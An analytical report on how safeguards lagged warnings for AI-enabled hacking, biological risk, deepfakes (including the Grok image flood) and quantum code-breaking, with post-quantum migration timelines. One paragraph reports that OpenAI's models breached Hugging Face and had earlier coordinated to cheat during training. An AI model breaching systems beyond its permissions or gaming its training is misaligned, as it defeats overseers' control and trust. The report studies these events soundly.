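The race to repair software before attackers exploit it became public on 21 October 2026, when the developers of PHP released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. An estimated 70% of websites use this programming language. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026), security researchers had found the flaws in audits with OpenAI and Google models and reported them responsibly.

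But word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would work faster than website owners could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported large-scale attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

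By convention, researchers publish the details of a flaw about 45 days after a patch is available, so that users have time to install it. In this case, attacks were working within five days of the patch. The delay offers little protection if attackers can work out the details that quickly. Restricting access to important sites for a few days did help, and it required no forecast because the sites' owners could decide to do it on their own.

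### Removing a skill from an open-weight model

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried a safeguard that might still work once a model's weights are public. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the model scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 90.5% without the removal and 33% for its predecessor.

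The measure doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model (about a quarter in log-odds). Much of hacking is ordinary programming skill applied to a harmful purpose, so a developer probably can't remove all hacking ability from a model and still have it program well. The approach may work better for dangers that depend more on rare knowledge, as some biological ones do.

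The test also can't show how easily someone could restore the missing skill. The weights became public on 4 November, and anyone with suitable data can now train the model further. Leicht wants researchers to find ways to remove dangerous abilities so that later training can't easily restore them. Until they do, the defences against open-weight models have to be outside the model, in repaired software or in the companies that sell DNA.

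### Why some mitigations were ready and others were late

Biology and cybersecurity had the same dated warning. In both fields, developers applied safeguards to their own models as soon as they considered those models dangerous, but protection for everyone else came later.

| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 2002, about synthetic DNA | 2018, about automated hacking |
| Dated warning about AI | July 2023 | July 2023 |
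| First model with strict safeguards or restricted release | May 2025 | April 2026 |
| Wide availability (estimates) | November 2025 to May 2026 | August 2026 to June 2027 |
| Protection outside the developer | October 2027, for federally funded buyers | April 2028, if repairs take two years |
| Unprotected period | 17 to 23 months | 10 to 20 months |

Whether a safeguard was ready depended mostly on whether one organization controlled it. Anthropic could switch on its classifiers or withhold Mythos Preview on its own, and Mozilla could repair its own browser. No one had comparable control over DNA screening. One president ordered a funding rule, the next replaced it, and a future administration could revise the current policy too. Companies can reverse their decisions just as easily, but these companies had less reason to, because the safeguards were only a small burden.

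The number of parties who had to act also made a large difference. Repairing open-source software requires someone to find the flaw, someone to check it, a maintainer to fix it and every user to install the fix. DNA screening requires the White House, NIST, hundreds of research institutions and their suppliers to cooperate, and covering private buyers requires Congress too. Safeguards in open-weight models are even harder to make effective, because they fail if one capable developer leaves them out or one user removes them.

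Concrete warnings helped those who could act on them. Each Glasswing report identified a particular flaw, and Anthropic's classifiers target a narrow list of dangerous subjects. But a concrete warning was not enough for DNA screening. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to buy a fragment of smallpox DNA by post. The purchase showed exactly what was wrong, but the United States still had no binding screening rule for most of the next two decades.

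In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face. The warning for this had been much vaguer. In his 2023 testimony, Amodei listed loss of control as a long-term risk, beyond the two to three years he gave for biology and hacking. OpenAI had a closer warning weeks earlier, when its models coordinated to cheat during training, but according to a timeline cited by CSIS, the company patched the immediate flaws and resumed training.

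## How mitigations for deepfakes and quantum code-breaking were timed

Amodei's warning about biology and hacking, which gave a timeframe, is only three years old. The dangers of deepfakes and quantum code-breaking have longer records, so they are a better test of whether early warning is enough. Deepfakes are realistic AI-made images, videos or recordings of real people. Quantum code-breaking would require a quantum computer large enough to break the encryption that protects most internet traffic.

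### How deepfakes spread

A Reddit forum for deepfakes opened on 2 November 2017 and soon had several thousand visitors, according to Timothy Anderson of Stanford University. Its members used AI to put the faces of female celebrities onto performers in pornographic videos. VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies* reports that VICE's technology site published the first in-depth report in December, and that by mid-January 2018 hobbyists had released FakeApp, a program that ordinary users could run. The diffusion delay, from the forum's opening to FakeApp's release, was about two and a half months.

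The best-known warnings about deepfakes came slightly too late to forecast the technology itself. Brundage and colleagues included manipulated video in their malicious-use report of February 2018. In July, Chesney and Citron (2018) wrote in *Deep Fakes* that the technology would spread quickly to both skilled and unskilled users and become harder to detect. The warning times were therefore negative, at about −3 and −8 months respectively.

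Both warnings still came years before most of the harm. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women* (January 2019) reported that people were already making deepfakes of ordinary women from photos found online. The largest known incident came seven years later. Society had no time to prepare for the first videos, but it had plenty of time to prepare for mass misuse.

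### What held back each defence

Websites were the first to act. According to *The crackdown on AI-assisted fake porn is starting* (Cafolla, 2018), Reddit and the video host Gfycat had begun removing deepfakes by 1 February 2018. Both companies acted quickly, but each controlled only its own site, and people already had FakeApp on their computers.

Detection tools also came early, with the US Defense Department producing its first tools for catching deepfakes by August 2018 (Price, 2018, *Research Paper*). One early method looked for faces that never blinked, because the photos used to train deepfake software rarely showed people with their eyes closed. Makers of deepfakes could correct this by adding such photos. Detectors are trained to spot the traces that known generators leave, so they can miss videos from new generators, which leave different traces. In a contest that Facebook ran in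 2019 and 2020, the best program correctly classified about 83% of the videos in the public test, but only about 65% in a hidden test with unfamiliar material.

Even a perfect detector would solve only part of the deepfake problem. It could stop a forged video of a politician from deceiving voters, but a fake pornographic video humiliates the woman it depicts even when viewers know it is fake, so she needs it removed or, preferably, never made.

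A federal law took much longer. President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are authentic or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). Platforms had a year to set up a removal process. Since 19 May 2026, they have had to remove an image and any identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (Inside Privacy, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act’s Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*, 2026).

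If wide availability began with FakeApp in January 2018, people in the United States went 88 months without a federal criminal ban and 100 months without a federal right to have the images removed. (Some states passed their own laws sooner.)

Speech law caused part of the delay. The US Constitution protects many false statements, and a 1996 statute generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. But neither prevented Congress from passing a narrow law about intimate images, in a vote that Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan call a resounding demonstration of bipartisan cooperation. A better explanation for much of the delay is probably that no federal agency was responsible for the problem until the Act assigned it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers.

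The Act also leaves much of the work to victims. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a removal request must include a signature, enough information to find the image, a good-faith statement that it is nonconsensual, and contact details. The law firm adds that some of the platforms' duties remain unclear, including how hard they must look for copies. A platform that ignores a request can face a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*. Platforms that can't tell whether a request is honest may therefore delete lawful images to avoid the risk of a penalty.

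### The Grok images

On 29 December 2025, X users gained a feature that let Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, alter photos of real people. They could ask it to remove someone's clothes or put the person in a bikini, and Grok posted the result publicly. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that the feature was limited to paying users on 9 January and that technical restrictions on undressing people followed on 14 January.

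The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok posted over 11 days to estimate how many were sexualised. AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total, or roughly 190 a minute, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports a separate New York Times estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

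Because the sample was so large, sampling error in the 3 million figure is only about 30,000 in either direction. There is more uncertainty about what counts as sexualised and how well the software recognised it. The group also estimated that about 23,000 images depicted children, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). That estimate is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could make it wrong by about a fifth.

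The criminal ban was already in force, but the removal duty was still more than four months away. That duty would have helped only partly. Victims would have had to find each image and request its removal while Grok was posting over 270,000 sexualised images a day. The requirement to remove identical copies would not have covered slightly different versions, and many of the bikini pictures may not be explicit enough for the Act to cover them.

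A safeguard in Grok itself would have worked much better, and xAI could have added one without Congress or any other company. The flood of images led several countries to ban Grok and drew protests from regulators (SpaceDaily). xAI added technical restrictions 16 days after the feature's launch, but it could have added them before launch because this was the oldest and best-known misuse of the technology. In biology and hacking, developers that controlled a safeguard had it ready in time, but Grok shows that a developer can control a safeguard and still not choose to use it in time.

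### Why a quantum computer threatens encryption

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never communicated before, such as a customer's and a bank's, agree on a secret key. Anyone can use the bank's public key to lock a message, but only the bank's private key opens it. In RSA, one of the most common systems, the public key contains a number N that is the product of two large primes. Multiplying the primes is easy, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from an N of the recommended size in a practical amount of time. Anyone who did recover them could work out the private key.

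In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to do it. The method starts by choosing a number *a* that has no factor in common with N, and looks at the remainders when *a*, *a*², *a*³ and so on are divided by N. These remainders repeat after some number of steps *r*, called the period. If *r* is even, then

(a^(r/2) − 1) × (a^(r/2) + 1)

is a multiple of N, and each bracket usually shares a factor with it. For N = 15 and a = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then repeat, so r = 4. The brackets are 48 and 50. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and for 50 and 15 it is 5, which gives 15 = 3 × 5. If a choice of *a* fails, another will usually work.

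Finding the period is the hard part, as it can be extremely long when N has hundreds of digits. A quantum computer can process a combination of many exponents at once and make the results interfere, so that a measurement is likely to reveal the period. A variant of the method breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the main alternative to RSA. Ciphers that use a single shared secret key, such as AES, are much less vulnerable.

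Existing quantum computers are too small for this. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, cites predictions that a large enough machine may be 10 to 20 years away, and says most industry experts expect one, possibly as soon as the 2030s. But spies can copy encrypted data now and store it until such a machine exists to decrypt it. The National Security Agency (NSA, 2026), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, says adversaries are already doing this.

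The protection therefore has to be in place well before the machine is. If data must stay secret for *S* years, a new encryption system has a lead time of L years and the machine arrives W years after work begins, all the data is safe only if

L + S ≤ W.

A medical record that should stay private for 20 years needs the new encryption by 2020 if the machine arrives in 2040.

### From Shor's algorithm to the migration deadlines

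The replacement, post-quantum cryptography, runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems that Shor's method doesn't solve. In 2016 NIST, the US standards body, invited cryptographers to submit designs and try to break each other's. It published its principal standards on 13 August 2024 (*NIST Releases Post-Quantum Encryption Standards*, 2024), after an eight-year effort (Physics World, *NIST publishes first set of ‘finalized’ post-quantum encryption standards*).

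After a standard is chosen, organisations still need time to find and replace their old cryptography. An executive order of June 2026 set deadlines for the federal government's most valuable and sensitive systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine, these systems must use the new methods for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, by the end of 2031. The earlier federal target was 2035 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

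| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From Shor's algorithm to NIST's competition | 1994 to 2016 | 22 years |
| From the competition to the standards | 2016 to August 2024 | 8 years |
| From the standards to the key-agreement deadline | August 2024 to December 2030 | 6 years 4 months |
| From the standards to the signature deadline | August 2024 to December 2031 | 7 years 4 months |

If agencies meet the deadlines, the lead time is 14 to 15 years from the start of the competition. GAO's range of 10 to 20 years from now puts the machine between 2036 and 2046, or 20 to 30 years after the competition started. That leaves at least five years to spare for anything that has to be safe only at the moment of use, but it isn't enough for long-lived secrets. If the machine arrives in 2036, data that has to stay secret for 10 years is exposed if someone copies it between 2026 and the end of 2030.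 Data that has to stay secret for 25 years is at risk even if the machine arrives in 2046.

Signatures can have a later deadline than encryption because an attacker can't forge one until a code-breaking quantum computer exists. The exception is equipment that its owner can't easily update. NSA warns that devices bought today may check their own software with old signatures for as long as they are in use. New commercial systems for national security must therefore support the new algorithms from 2027, according to an October announcement by NSA (2026).

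### How far adoption has come

Web traffic has moved quickly to post-quantum encryption. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (October 2025) reported that most human traffic to its network, which carries a large share of the web, used it. For all requests, including those from bots, the share rose from 32% in the third quarter of 2025 to 57% a year later (TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), using Cloudflare's data). Most users switched without doing anything, because browser makers included the new method in updates and Cloudflare enabled it for every site it serves.

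These figures overstate the progress of the whole migration because they cover only key agreement, and only on the connection between a visitor and Cloudflare. The website's own server, behind Cloudflare, may still use older methods. Signatures are harder to replace because the new ones are larger. Cloudflare's *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC, all 2,420 bytes of it* describes the extra engineering needed to handle them in the internet's address system. Each of the new signatures it discusses takes up 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. Cloudflare now aims for full post-quantum security by 2029.

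Government agencies are much further behind. GAO examined 24 of them and found that none had fully carried out three basic preparations, including listing where they used vulnerable cryptography and estimating the cost of replacing it. An agency needs that list to replace its old cryptography by 2030. Many agencies also lacked experts in the subject. The findings come from a sensitive September 2025 report, so agencies may have improved since, particularly because the budget office told them in June 2026 to submit migration plans (Kelley (2026), in *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption*).

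### AI finds weaknesses first

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Planners had expected a quantum computer to be the first serious threat to this cryptography. The companies had already told the US government, and they are keeping their methods secret. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

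Three days before the companies' statement, the NSA had urged operators of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. The urgency alarmed many people. But *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes US officials as saying that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Without the details, outsiders can't judge how close the weaknesses are to a usable attack.

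The companies say that NIST's post-quantum standards don't share these weaknesses. A defence built against one threat may therefore also work against another that arrived sooner. If attackers could already exploit the weaknesses, the federal deadline for key agreement would be four years late. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to migrate their own systems by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Evidently, at least a company with skilled engineers and control of its own software can cut much of a long lead time by giving the work higher priority.

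The new standards carry some risk as well. In November 2026 Anthropic shared a new attack on lattice problems, which underlie two of the main standards. Otto's report linked the attack to NSA's advisory, but the companies say it is unrelated to the weaknesses they disclosed in December. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack needs a large quantum computer and that using it against the current standards would take vastly more computation than older attacks that were already impractical. Cryptographers are worried because longer keys would add much less protection against quantum attacks than they had thought, and because somebody will probably improve the method.

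The group recommends continuing the migration, because a much smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the old systems. It also recommends more standards based on different mathematics, and software that lets users replace a method quickly. NIST's practice of inviting attacks on proposed methods before adopting them also helps. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how its researchers had used an AI model to significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. The attack did not affect any production system.

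### Why the two records differ

Shor's algorithm made the threat of quantum code-breaking unusually precise because it identifies which mathematical problems a quantum computer would solve. NIST could therefore list the vulnerable standards and their replacements, as it does in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). Nobody can write such a list for deepfakes, because the same software can make a film scene, a satire or an abusive image, and the difference often depends on consent, which a detector can't determine.

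The precision alone didn't produce a defence, though. Shor's result was public for 22 years before NIST began its competition, and progress was much faster once a body with the necessary expertise took on the task. Deepfakes followed a similar pattern. Nobody was in charge for more than seven years, but the Act then required platforms to have a removal process within a year of its signature.

Browser makers could switch on the new encryption without taking anything away from users, but limits on deepfakes restrict what people can make and publish. xAI's restrictions, for example, removed a feature that many of its users wanted. Such limits give some people a reason to resist even when the technical fix is simple.

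These two cases can't establish that precise threats with a responsible body get timely defences and diffuse ones don't. They differ in too many ways, including warning time. The warning about deepfakes came after they had appeared, while the warning about quantum computers came several decades ahead. With 30 years' warning, Congress might have had a deepfake law ready too. The quantum defence also looks successful partly because no quantum attack has tested it yet. DNA screening is a counterexample, because it went two decades without binding rules despite a fairly precise threat, a technical fix and suppliers who wanted common rules.

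Broader reviews help only a little in estimating the usual delay. The UCLA Law Review article on technological risk found that regulators had done better with familiar hazards and small groups of operators, which fits the contrast between deepfakes and quantum code-breaking, but it doesn't give a typical delay. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (two volumes, 2001 and 2013) collects dozens of case histories. In one, a British factory inspector reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999. The agency chose many of its cases because the response was late, so their average would overstate the usual delay.

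The second volume addresses part of this problem by asking how often early warnings are wrong. It examines 88 supposed false alarms and concludes that only four really were false alarms. This is some evidence that regulators more often err by waiting than by acting too soon, but the cases are mostly health and environmental hazards, and critics of regulation might classify them differently. To estimate a typical lag, researchers would need to list the warnings made in some past year, including those that came to nothing, and follow each one.
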